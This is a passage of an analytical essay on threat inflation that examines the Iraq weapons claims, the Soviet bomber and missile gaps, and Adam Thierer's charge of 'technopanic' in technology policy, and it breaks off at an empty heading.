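# Threat inflation: from the missile gap to charges of AI technopanic

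## What threat inflation means, and the case of Iraq's weapons

Threat inflation is the exaggeration of a danger to win support for a policy, a budget or a law. The term comes from the study of American foreign policy, but the practice is older. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, recalls Senator Arthur Vandenberg telling President Truman in 1947 that he would have to "scare the hell" out of Americans if he wanted them to take on international communism. The term became popular after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which the US government had justified by citing weapons that turned out not to exist. Scholars also apply it to earlier scares such as the Soviet missile gap. In 2013 Adam Thierer applied it to technology policy, and people who warn of catastrophe from AI are now accused of threat inflation too.

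### The definition

Discussions of threat inflation usually start with the definition in Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009): an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify".

"Elites" includes presidents and cabinet members, but it must also include people outside the government. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) gives much of the credit for the Bush administration's success in selling the Iraq war to Kenneth Pollack, an analyst outside the administration. Pollack's book won over moderates and liberals who would never have trusted the White House. Some of the most alarming reports came from Iraqi exiles who stood to gain from Saddam Hussein's fall. An elite, then, is roughly anyone with the standing or access to shape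 what the public hears about a danger.

Whether a claim goes "beyond" the evidence depends on what the evidence supported when the speaker made it, not on what came out later. Kaufmann offers four signs of inflation that an observer could in principle notice at the time. A claim may go further than disinterested experts would find plausible. The speaker may assume the worst on several largely unrelated questions, which an impartial analyst would be unlikely to do. The speaker may accept alarming intelligence on weaker grounds than reassuring intelligence. Or the speaker may argue in a circle, as officials did when they cited Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. An observer needs trustworthy experts to judge plausibility but can spot a circular argument in a speech without them.

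It is unclear who could supply the disinterested analysis. Intelligence agencies know the most, but they answer to the officials whose claims need checking. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on why American leaders exaggerate dangers, points out that information about threats comes mostly from the government or from analysts with ties to it, since few others can afford to monitor foreign missiles. Thrall and Cramer report a more basic objection from the political scientist Ronald Krebs, who argues that a threat can always be interpreted in many ways and that usually nobody can separate the plausible interpretations from the implausible ones at the time.

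Thrall and Cramer concede that many scholars, including several of their own contributors, find the definition imperfect. It doesn't specify whether the speaker must be insincere, and an official who honestly believes in an exaggerated danger is also trying to create more concern than the evidence justifies. The Cato chapter counts any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and adds that this "need not involve lying". In its example, a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire hears a warning about avalanches, with stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but the warning leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. The chapter also acknowledges that it can be hard to tell a prudent warning from an inflated one, especially when warning people is the speaker's job.

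### What officials claimed about Iraq, and what others knew

Until 2002 most American experts thought the United States could contain Iraq, as did some future members of the Bush administration. Condoleezza Rice, later the national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that Iraq could never use weapons of mass destruction, because retaliation would obliterate the country. But from late summer 2002, administration officials said that nothing would deter Hussein, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he would soon have nuclear weapons, and that he already had chemical and biological ones. Kaufmann argues that people inside and outside the government had the information to refute nearly all of these claims before the war. The evidence against some of them was much stronger than against others, though.

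The nuclear claim mattered most, since only a nuclear attack threatened to be worse than September 11. Vice President Dick Cheney said that Hussein would acquire nuclear weapons "fairly soon". That autumn the CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years just to make enough fissile material for a bomb. The British government estimated at least five years if sanctions collapsed, and never while they held. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had dismantled most of the old program by November 1992. Enrichment plants are also large, fixed installations that are very difficult to hide.

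The main new evidence was a shipment of aluminum tubes. Rice said they were only really suited to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Analysts at the State and Energy departments disagreed. Outside experts and the IAEA pointed out that the tubes' coating was suitable for rockets but not for centrifuges, and that Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far too many for enrichment but a reasonable number for artillery. President Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. The claim was based on forged documents, one of which bore the supposed signature of a minister who had left office eleven years earlier.

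Inspectors returned to Iraq and worked essentially without hindrance between December 2002 and March 2003. By March 7 they had visited 141 sites, and they reported no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear program. Their analysis, about as disinterested as any in international politics, was public two weeks before the invasion. Cheney replied on television that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency was wrong.

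The al-Qaeda claim was even weaker. It rested partly on a reported meeting in Prague between the hijacker Mohammed Atta and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The only source was a Czech informant whom Czech intelligence did not believe, and the FBI and the CIA both concluded that no meeting had taken place. Cheney was still calling the report credible in September 2002. The claim also rested on Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a terrorist leader with links to Ansar al-Islam, an Islamist group in northern Iraq. But Ansar operated in territory that Hussein did not control, and its founders had set it up to overthrow him.

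Inspectors could not determine whether Hussein was beyond deterrence, because that depended on how he thought. Pollack inferred recklessness from seven of Hussein's decisions between 1974 and 1993. Kaufmann examines the same seven and finds Hussein mostly cautious. Hussein invaded Kuwait, for instance, after the American ambassador had told him that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute, and in the war that followed he did not use his chemical weapons against an opponent that had hinted at nuclear retaliation. Kaufmann's reading is more convincing, and an intelligence estimate of October 2002 also judged an unprovoked Iraqi attack unlikely. But both readings are interpretations of history, and a fair-minded analyst could have been less sure than Kaufmann is.

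The record on chemical and biological weapons looks quite different. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and the Kurds, and had obstructed UN inspectors for years. It could not account for ingredients of the nerve agent VX or for growth media for anthrax. Freedman thinks it was not unreasonable to infer that Iraq had hidden them. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, had a gut feeling that the Iraqis were concealing something, and many opponents of the war assumed the same. But the evidence could not support certainty. The Defense Intelligence Agency had "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons, but in March 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said of Iraq's weapons that "we know where they are".

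After the invasion, David Kay led the American search for the weapons. He reported in October 2003 that Hussein had still wanted nuclear weapons, but that his team had found no significant steps toward building them since 1998. The following January, he said of the chemical and biological stockpiles, "I don't think they existed".

Most Americans had believed the claims. In polls from late 2002, 70 to 90 percent expected Hussein to attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction sooner or later. In polls between February 2002 and February 2003, 61 to 90 percent thought Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. The earliest of those polls came half a year before the administration's campaign, so the campaign can't account for all of the belief. Its effect on support for an invasion is easier to see. Support was 74 percent in November 2001, fell to about 50 percent by August 2002, and rose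 to 66 percent by March 2003. Officials regained lost support, which is a smaller achievement than creating a majority from nothing, but it may well have been enough to make the war possible.

### Why the claims prevailed

In theory, a democracy's marketplace of ideas should prevent threat inflation, because the press, independent experts, the legislature and the opposition criticize weak claims, which then lose support. Kaufmann gives five reasons why the marketplace failed in the case of Iraq, and the most interesting concerns how the administration changed the subject.

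He takes the mechanism from the theorists Kenneth Arrow and William Riker. A faction that keeps losing to a settled majority on one question can raise a second question that splits that majority. If enough people come to think the second question is more important, the faction wins without changing anyone's mind on the first. American Republicans did this in the 1850s, when politics turned from economic policy, where they were in the minority, to slavery, which divided the Democrats. In 2002 the first question was whether the United States could contain Iraqi aggression in the Middle East, and the second was whether Hussein might attack the United States directly. People who were content with containment in the Gulf could still support a war of self-defense.

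The White House also controlled the intelligence. Before Congress voted in October 2002, the White House released part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, including the State Department's view that the tubes had no nuclear purpose. These became public in July 2003. Kaufmann's third reason is that the presidency has an authority on national security that no critic can match. His fourth is that the institutions that should have pushed back mostly didn't. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and by his account none of them questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or his nuclear program. In a study of two weeks of network news in early 2003, more than half of the 393 sources were American officials, and only 4 percent were Americans expressing doubt.

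The fifth reason is the shock of September 11. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) sets out competing explanations of the failure, and Krebs objects that the attacks explain nearly all of it and the powers of the presidency explain little. Frightened people focus more on what is possible than on what is probable. Even the administration considered an Iraqi strike on an American city improbable, but after September 11 it was thinkable, and opponents had no reply the public would accept. Krebs calls this rhetorical coercion, meaning that Democrats fell silent because they had run out of winning arguments, whether or not they were convinced.

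In his original article, Kaufmann gives the September 11 attacks a smaller part. He grants that they made an assault by some other enemy easier to imagine and left people less skeptical of anything that promised safety. But Iraq had nothing to do with them. If officials could use the attacks to justify war with an unrelated country, he reasons, they could probably have used some other shock, and nobody can say that this one was necessary. His other four causes are more or less permanent features of American government. Daniel Nexon, in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), finds Krebs largely persuasive but sees a risk of circular reasoning, in which the opposition's failure is taken as proof that it could not have succeeded. Better organized opponents might have found arguments that no analyst can now reconstruct.

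If Krebs is right, failures on this scale should be rare and should follow catastrophes, but if Kaufmann is right, they can happen in ordinary times.

### Four accounts of why it happens

The explanations so far address why the claims succeeded. Thrall and Cramer sort explanations of why officials made them into four groups: realist, psychological, domestic political and constructivist.

Realists argue that no government can be certain of another's intentions and that underestimating a threat can be disastrous. Responsible leaders therefore give heavy weight to worst-case estimates, which describe what an adversary could do rather than what it will probably do. They give these estimates even more weight after a surprise attack. On this view, much of what looks like threat inflation is honest overestimation by people who believed their figures and had reasons for them. Realists expect no remedy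 beyond somewhat better intelligence. Their account fits the claims about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons well. It fits the nuclear claim much less well, because inspections had reduced the uncertainty there and officials did not become less confident.

Psychologists look for the error in how people process evidence, even when the evidence should be adequate. Robert Jervis, the best-known proponent of this view, argues that almost everyone read scattered and ambiguous signs as proof of active programs because Hussein's past had led them to expect such programs. One bias, the fundamental attribution error, leads people to explain other people's conduct by character and their own by circumstances. It would lead them to infer that Hussein obstructed inspectors because he was hiding weapons. Freedman suggests other reasons: Hussein thought the inspectors were spies, and he did not want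 his enemies to learn how weak he had become. Freedman also describes analysts who assumed that Iraq was rebuilding its arsenal and therefore discounted innocent explanations for what appeared in satellite images.

The domestic political account explains threat inflation by incentives. The Cato chapter argues that the costs of an ambitious foreign policy are spread thinly over all taxpayers, who have little reason to study the matter, while the benefits go to a few agencies and groups with every reason to promote the danger. Kaufmann argues that in the case of Iraq, officials knew what policy they wanted and picked the intelligence to support it. He quotes Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, who said afterwards that they had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was "the one issue that everyone could agree on". That is weaker evidence than it looks, since people often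 lead with an argument that their colleagues accept and that they also believe themselves. The suppressed dissents, and the repetition of the Prague and Niger stories after the CIA had rejected both, are harder to explain innocently.

Constructivists hold that a society's identity and norms shape which dangers its leaders perceive and which arguments its public will consider. Cramer's chapter attributes Democratic votes for the war to a norm of militarized patriotism, under which politicians have to look strong on defense. Such a norm would also make them reluctant to defend a foreign dictator's good sense. This would explain Kaufmann's observation that the claim about Hussein's intentions drew the least debate, even though officials offered hardly any evidence for it.

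The four are partly compatible. Cramer, for example, holds both that the administration inflated the threat deliberately and that patriotic norms made Congress go along. But they disagree about sincerity, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps observed in a 2011 review of the volume. Kaufmann and Cramer see deliberate exaggeration, while Jervis sees honest error. The Iraq case probably involved both, in proportions that varied from claim to claim. Kreps also cautions that scholars who reason from Iraq alone may come to see threat inflation everywhere.

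### Error, inflation and motive

A claim about a threat is inflated when it goes beyond the evidence available at the time, whether or not it later proves wrong. Blix's gut feeling about hidden weapons was mistaken, but it wasn't inflation, because he presented it as a suspicion, went on looking, and reported what he found. Rumsfeld's "we know where they are" went beyond what he knew in March 2003, and that would still be true if Kay's team had later found a forgotten store of anthrax. The dissents of 2002 are therefore more useful for judging inflation than the failure to find weapons by 2004.

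A speaker's motive, likewise, does not settle whether the threat is real. Kaufmann argues that Bush and his senior officials wanted Hussein gone from early 2001. If so, that is a good reason to check their claims carefully, but it has no bearing on whether there were centrifuges in Iraq, which inspectors had to find out. The exiles had an obvious interest in an invasion, but one of them might still have known where a laboratory was. Freedman quotes a member of Tony Blair's entourage as saying of the mood in London before the war, "We felt we were right", but sincerity does not prove that a threat is real either.

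## The Soviet bomber and missile gaps

American analysts twice greatly overestimated the Soviet nuclear force. The bomber gap, from about 1955 to 1958, was a supposed Soviet lead in aircraft that could reach the United States, and the missile gap, from 1957 to 1961, was a supposed lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Inspectors could not visit suspected weapons plants in the Soviet Union in the 1950s, as they later could in Iraq before the war there. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and the United States had hardly any spies there, so analysts had to estimate the size of the force from air shows, factory buildings and the radar tracks of test flights.

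### The bomber gap

In July 1955, American air attachés at Moscow's Aviation Day counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet jet bomber that seemed nearly as capable as the American B-52. They had probably counted some planes more than once. According to the CIA's history of the episode, *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, ten aircraft apparently circled the reviewing stand in different formations, and were probably all the Bisons in existence. The historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, called the flyby a deliberate trick, which is likely but unconfirmed.

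By early 1956 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a propeller-driven heavy bomber. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The agencies judged that the Soviets could build this force and probably would, but said they could not be confident of this.

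*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how analysts reached such numbers. Air Force intelligence worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs. It then assumed two shifts of workers, American rates of improvement and a second factory to come. Analysts also assumed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, so evidence that pointed toward 500 looked sound to them. CIA economists noticed that the tail numbers of the Bisons they saw ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed.

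The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. But the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956, and by 1958 better evidence and analysis had brought the forecasts close to the actual numbers. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

### The missile estimates

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Analysts whose predicted Soviet bombers had not appeared could now say that the effort had gone into missiles instead. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The March 1956 forecast was in fact for 700 heavy bombers, but there was little evidence for the figure of 500 ICBMs.

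The figure of 500 Soviet missiles appears in a costing exercise in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the estimate of that December. The estimators priced a large missile force to see whether the Soviet economy could afford one. Fifty trains carrying ten missiles each would cost about $2.5 billion, and hardened underground sites about $3.5 billion. They wrote that they had "selected arbitrarily" the figure of 500 and had no evidence that the Soviets planned such a program. But they concluded that it was feasible, and that the Soviets could have ten prototypes ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959 and 500 missiles two or at most three years later. A briefing note from the same month, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), shows that the agencies had just brought forward the date for the first ten from 1960–61.

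Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had worked on many of the estimates, reviewed them for the agency in November 1968. In his paper, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), he reads the 1957 estimate as allowing for 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961. The estimators backed away from that figure over the next two years. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), since published by the State Department, projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 the estimators put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, and later decided that even this was somewhat high.

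The best later count is four, so the 1957 figure was about 125 times too high and the 1960 projection 35 to 50 times too high. The table compares the February 1960 forecasts with the launcher numbers that CIA analysts later worked out, which Bird and Bird reproduce.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
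| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

### How the error arose

Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staff member, blames much of the public misperception on a mismatched comparison. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he explains that people compared a worst-case estimate of how many missiles the Soviets could build with the number that the United States planned to build.

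In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that earlier missile estimates were based on what the Soviets could theoretically do, and the new ones on what they would probably do. Critics suspected that the administration had closed the gap only by changing how it made the estimates. A year earlier, Gates's predecessor had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing to find out why the method had changed.

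Gates was right to change it, but the "probable" figure proved 35 to 50 times too high. The estimators had to assume what the Soviets wanted in order to judge what they would probably do. They calculated how many missiles an attack on American bomber bases and missile sites would require, and assumed that Soviet planners wanted a force that could both deter the United States and strike it first. They reported seeing no sign of a crash program, but did not consider that the Soviets might deploy almost no missiles for the time being.

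The first Soviet ICBM flew well, but it was huge, its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. In about 1958 the Soviets apparently decided for these reasons to deploy only a few and concentrate on a smaller successor. American radar could follow the successful tests but could not detect that decision, so the forecast was to that extent an honest overestimate based on the best evidence available.

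But there was also evidence against a large Soviet missile force. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range and rated none of the others as probable. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a program of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found the traces that so many would leave. Stoertz records that the estimators declined to treat a lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. This was fair while the U-2 had yet to photograph large parts of the country, but the limited coverage was a weaker explanation for finding no sign of such a large workforce.

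According to Kaplan, the CIA was slow to give up the forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. By August 1958 it had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the count must be wrong. He argued that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so the Soviets could not meet the forecast after only six, and the CIA must have missed some. A committee looked for the missing tests and found none. Dulles and his staff took several more months to accept that the forecast was wrong.

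In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. When his son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. He was hiding Soviet weakness, as Saddam Hussein hid Iraq's four decades later.

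### The estimators, the Air Force and Kennedy

The estimators were much less certain in private than the public debate suggested. Sherman Kent ran the office that wrote the estimates. In a draft briefing of February 1961, which Stoertz found in the files, Kent called the evidence on missile deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too serious to leave them out.

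The Air Force had more to gain from a high figure, since a large Soviet force would justify a large American one. But its forecast of 185 launchers for mid-1961 lay inside the range that the other agencies accepted. Its forecasts for later years were higher than theirs, because its intelligence chief believed that the Soviets were seeking "decisive military superiority" and would not stop at deterrence. It was also the last to lower its figures. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961), most agencies settled on 50 to 100 launchers and the Army and Navy on "a few", but the Air Force held out for at least 120. Some officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, gave briefings with photographs of barns and medieval monasteries where, they said, the Soviets were hiding missiles. These briefings are a much clearer case of threat inflation than anything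 in the main estimates.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. That October he said on television that the Soviets were going to be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Dulles had briefed him on Soviet missiles on July 23, 1960, according to a letter by Dulles. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Day cites the letter in *Of myths and missiles* to refute the popular excuse that nobody had shown Kennedy the intelligence.

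Even after the briefing, Kennedy's claim about numbers had official support, although he stated it with more confidence than the estimators had. The official projection for mid-1961 was still about 140 to 200 Soviet launchers, and American plans from 1957 had called for only 65 Atlas missiles by that year. It is therefore not obvious that the briefing should have silenced him. He also said that if the country had to err, he wanted it to "err on the side of security". As president he joked, on a tape that the JFK Library played at its panel, that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread the myth.

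### Who was responsible

Stoertz admits that the estimates were far too high, but argues that they contributed to the crisis without causing it. He blames the shock of the Soviet successes in 1957 and the public comparisons with American plans, which intelligence officers did not make. He had worked on the estimates himself, so his verdict deserves some skepticism. He is right that Sputnik frightened people before the estimate of December 1957 existed. But the forecasts of how many missiles the Soviets would have in 1961 came from the estimates, and people in the Air Force leaked the highest ones.

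Thielmann argues that the Air Force gained institutionally from high estimates, the Democrats gained politically from repeating them, and the two reinforced each other. He grants that their motives are hard to establish. His account explains very well why the highest figures got the most attention, but not why everybody's figures were so high. In February 1960 the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, still expected about 140 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, or 35 times the true number. The CIA had no missiles to buy, although it wanted to establish itself in military analysis. Since agencies with opposed interests made nearly the same mistake, the likelier source is the evidence and assumptions they shared.

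### What the satellites settled

On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile bases, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. That August the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. His word alone was not enough, but by September intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs, and had found none at many suspected sites.

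The new estimate, published in the State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again, putting the number at about 50. The other agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, while the Air Force forecast about 250. The actual number was 91. The photographs could show what the Soviets had built but not what they intended, and the estimators still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable.

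The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed gap. Kaplan told the library's audience that senior officials understood this by about March 1961, but the country still built 1,000 ICBMs. According to Naftali, Kennedy asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara why they had to buy so many, and the answer was political. Nobody wanted to risk a new Soviet program that would put the United States behind four years later. The buildup continued after officials stopped believing in the gap, so the scare can't be its whole cause, but the scare had probably made a smaller force very hard to justify. Kaplan thinks the American buildup may have led the Soviet Union to match it, though others believe the Soviets would have built as many anyway.

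### The opposite error

Albert Wohlstetter was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In an influential 1959 article, he contributed to the scare by warning that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. He insisted that counting missiles on each side was irrelevant, but Kaplan argues that Wohlstetter's warning rested on the same pessimistic estimates.

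In 1974 Wohlstetter compared American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s with what the Soviets had actually deployed, and found that most of the forecasts were too low. The Soviet force grew from 91 launchers in mid-1963 to more than a thousand by 1970, so the estimators of September 1961 had been right that Soviet leaders wanted a large force. Later forecasters may have overcorrected for the embarrassment of the missile gap, although a count of errors cannot establish that. The forecasts were low even though the Air Force and its contractors stood to gain from high estimates throughout the decade. Wohlstetter was not a neutral party, but the low forecasts he counted are evidence against the claim that officials always exaggerate, which the missile gap is sometimes cited to prove.

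## Thierer's charge of technopanic

In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) argued that most fears about digital technology come from bad reasoning and exaggerated dangers, and that these fears push governments to restrict inventions before anyone knows whether they are harmful. Thierer was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. He later made much the same argument about AI.

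### From fear to law

Thierer begins with a scheme for fear appeals from the philosopher Douglas Walton. Someone making a fear appeal describes a frightening situation, claims that a certain action will bring it about, and concludes that you should not take that action. Thierer's first example is the argument that violent video games make children violent, so adults should not let children play them. He finds four weaknesses in it. Researchers dispute whether the games cause violence. A violent child may have other troubles, such as problems at home. Children react differently to the same game. And even if some games harm some children, parents can screen games or talk about them, so a general ban doesn't follow.

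When a society accepts such an argument, the result is a technopanic, which Thierer defines as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, especially one that young people use. He treats it as a kind of moral panic, a concept that the sociologist Stanley Cohen developed in the 1970s. In a moral panic, people come to see a group or activity as a threat to society's values. The press portrays it in stereotypes, and editors, bishops, politicians and accredited experts condemn it and propose solutions. Thierer adds that a true panic includes an effort to demonize and then control a technology.

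Thierer calls threat inflation the rhetorical device most crucial to all technopanics, and takes his definition of it from Cramer and Thrall. His examples include warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor" or a "cyber 9/11", and a privacy researcher's comparison of the data held by advertising firms to toxic waste. He accepts that data leaks can lose people money or damage their reputations, but objects that they don't threaten anyone's life.

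Thierer gives six reasons why pessimists dominate these debates. Parents worry about whatever their children take up, and people remember the past as better than it was. Bad news sells. Advocacy groups, security firms and business rivals profit from alarm, and intellectuals look down on popular tastes. The sixth reason is the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself, which leads people to support censorship to protect others.

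Thierer's strongest evidence is that some groups profit from exaggerated threats. Some companies that sold age-verification software pressed lawmakers to make it compulsory. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whose income grows with the threats it identifies, repeatedly valued the online trade in child pornography at $20 billion a year, and a *Wall Street Journal* columnist found that it had no evidence for the figure. But companies can also profit from reassurance, and Google and Facebook have always had a very large stake in persuading people that their products are harmless. Thierer quotes the economist Julian Simon's complaint that special interests warn of shortages while nobody has the same stake in good news, which may be true of timber but doesn't apply to these companies.

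These forces reinforce one another in what Thierer calls a fear cycle, which can happen without anyone planning it or being insincere. Researchers can more easily get grants to study a problem than to show that there isn't one. The press reports their most alarming results, politicians respond to a worried public, and the attention creates demand for more research.

Thierer thinks the cycle is dangerous because it can lead governments to write the precautionary principle into law. He defines the principle as the rule that nobody may use an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. Nobody can prove the absence of every possible harm, so the rule would forbid nearly everything, including inventions that would reduce older dangers. Thierer gives Gmail as an example of what such a rule might have blocked. In 2004 some privacy groups campaigned to stop Google from scanning emails to choose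 advertisements, but by mid-2012 about 425 million people were using the service.

H. Sterling Burnett, another critic of the principle, acknowledges that it also has milder forms. He describes the general idea as taking precautions against a possible harm even when the scientific evidence is uncertain. Such a precaution could be a warning label or a trial period, and Thierer's objection about impossible proof does not apply to those.

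### Three scares

In July 1995 *Time* ran a cover story on internet pornography that relied largely on a study by Martin Rimm, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Thierer, Rimm reported that 83.5 percent of online images were pornographic. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress had already quoted it. Congress soon passed the Communications Decency Act, which sought to ban indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 1997.

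This is a good example of a bad number, though Thierer's version needs two corrections. *Time* applied the 83.5 percent only to the Usenet newsgroups where people stored digital images, a small part of the internet. People later repeated the figure without that qualification, as does Thierer's article. The Senate had also voted 84 to 16 for a version of the act in mid-June 1995, before the *Time* story appeared, so although Rimm's study helped the bill's supporters, it can't have created the majority.

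The second scare concerned MySpace, an early social network. In 2005 and 2006, several state attorneys general and lawmakers claimed that such sites were a playground for sexual predators. In 2006, 410 members of the House of Representatives voted for the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have banned access to social networks in schools and libraries. The bill died in the Senate. Thierer counters the fear of abduction with a 2002 study for the Justice Department. Of an estimated 150,200 child abductions, only 115, or less than a tenth of a percent, were the kind parents most feared, in which a stranger takes a child far away. Family members, or people acting for them, committed the vast majority.

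The study shows that such kidnappings were rare, but it appeared before MySpace existed, so it could not measure MySpace's effect. People also feared more than kidnapping. An adult who meets a teenager online and persuades her to visit him may abuse her without abducting her, and the 115 cases are little evidence of how often that happened. Thierer has better support from the social media researcher danah boyd, who concluded that the myths about teenagers' risks on these sites had lost all connection with reality.

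The third case is the clearest, because investigators could check it. In November 2011 a blogger reported that Russian hackers had broken into a water utility in Springfield, Illinois, and caused a pump to fail. A state intelligence center had issued a report on the intrusion, and *The Washington Post* ran the story. Representative Jim Langevin, who was sponsoring a bill to extend regulation of private utilities, called the "potential attack" a "real wakeup call". The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security then found that there had been no attack. A contractor who helped maintain the system had logged in while traveling in Russia, and the pump had failed from unrelated electrical and mechanical causes.

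The intelligence center presented a guess as a finding. Langevin's statement is harder to classify because he described the attack as potential and had an official report to rely on. He drew a lesson from it too quickly, but this looks more like an honest mistake than the claims about Iraq's nuclear program, which officials repeated after inspectors had contradicted them.

### Hammers and uranium

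Thierer ranks four responses to a risky technology from most to least restrictive. Prohibition bans it. Anticipatory regulation permits it but limits its use in advance, for example through licenses. Resilience prepares people for the risk with education, labeling and tools such as parental controls. Adaptation leaves people to learn by trial and error. Society has adapted to hammers, for example, although they injure people and are occasionally used to commit murder, and nobody needs a license to own one. For most internet problems, Thierer recommends resilience, such as teaching children how to behave online instead of keeping them offline.

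Thierer accepts that prohibition may be the right answer for some technologies. He gives the example of uranium, which he writes that most governments forbid private citizens to own because unrestricted use could cause catastrophic destruction. He calls this an extreme case and moves on, but it limits his argument a good deal. Trial and error works only if people can survive the errors. Thierer himself quotes the journalist Tim Harford, who writes that adapting requires confidence that "the cost of failure is a cost we will be able to bear". So the first question about a new technology is whether its failures would be bearable, and we can't judge that for other technologies from a history of false alarms about websites.

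Thierer also says that any restriction must be based on evidence of clear harm or market failure. Evidence of uranium's harm has existed since Hiroshima. He does not say what a government should do about a technology whose first clear harm might be a catastrophe.

### Walton's own view of fear appeals

Thierer often treats fear appeals as logical fallacies, though in places he says only that they may be. Walton disagrees. The abstract of his book *Scare Tactics* (2000) describes some arguments from fear and threats as quite reasonable and others as highly suspicious. In a review of the book, Snoeck Henkemans (2001) explains that Walton sees a fear appeal as practical reasoning, in which a person decides against an action because of its bad consequences. The listener can ask critical questions, such as whether there is another way to avoid the danger or whether the proposed remedy has side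 effects. If the arguer can't answer them, the argument is weak. To call it a fallacy, a critic must show an error or deception so severe that it defeats the purpose of the conversation.

Whether a fear appeal is appropriate therefore depends on the purpose of the discussion. Walton thinks fear appeals are out of place in a critical discussion, where the participants are testing a disputed claim. But a legislature considering a ban has to decide what to do, and it can hardly do that without discussing what might go wrong.

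Cummings (2012), in *Scaring The Public*, goes further and defends fear appeals in public health as rationally warranted shortcuts in reasoning. One of her examples is a film about Hugh McCabe, a football coach dying of lung cancer, who tells viewers that he would not have the disease if he hadn't smoked. The film fits Walton's scheme as well as speeches about MySpace do, and its warning is correct, so the scheme alone can't separate good warnings from bad ones. Thierer's four objections to the argument about video games resemble Walton's critical questions and are much more useful than the scheme. Thierer only needs to show that the argument is weak, and the objections do that.

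### False alarms and the word "panic"

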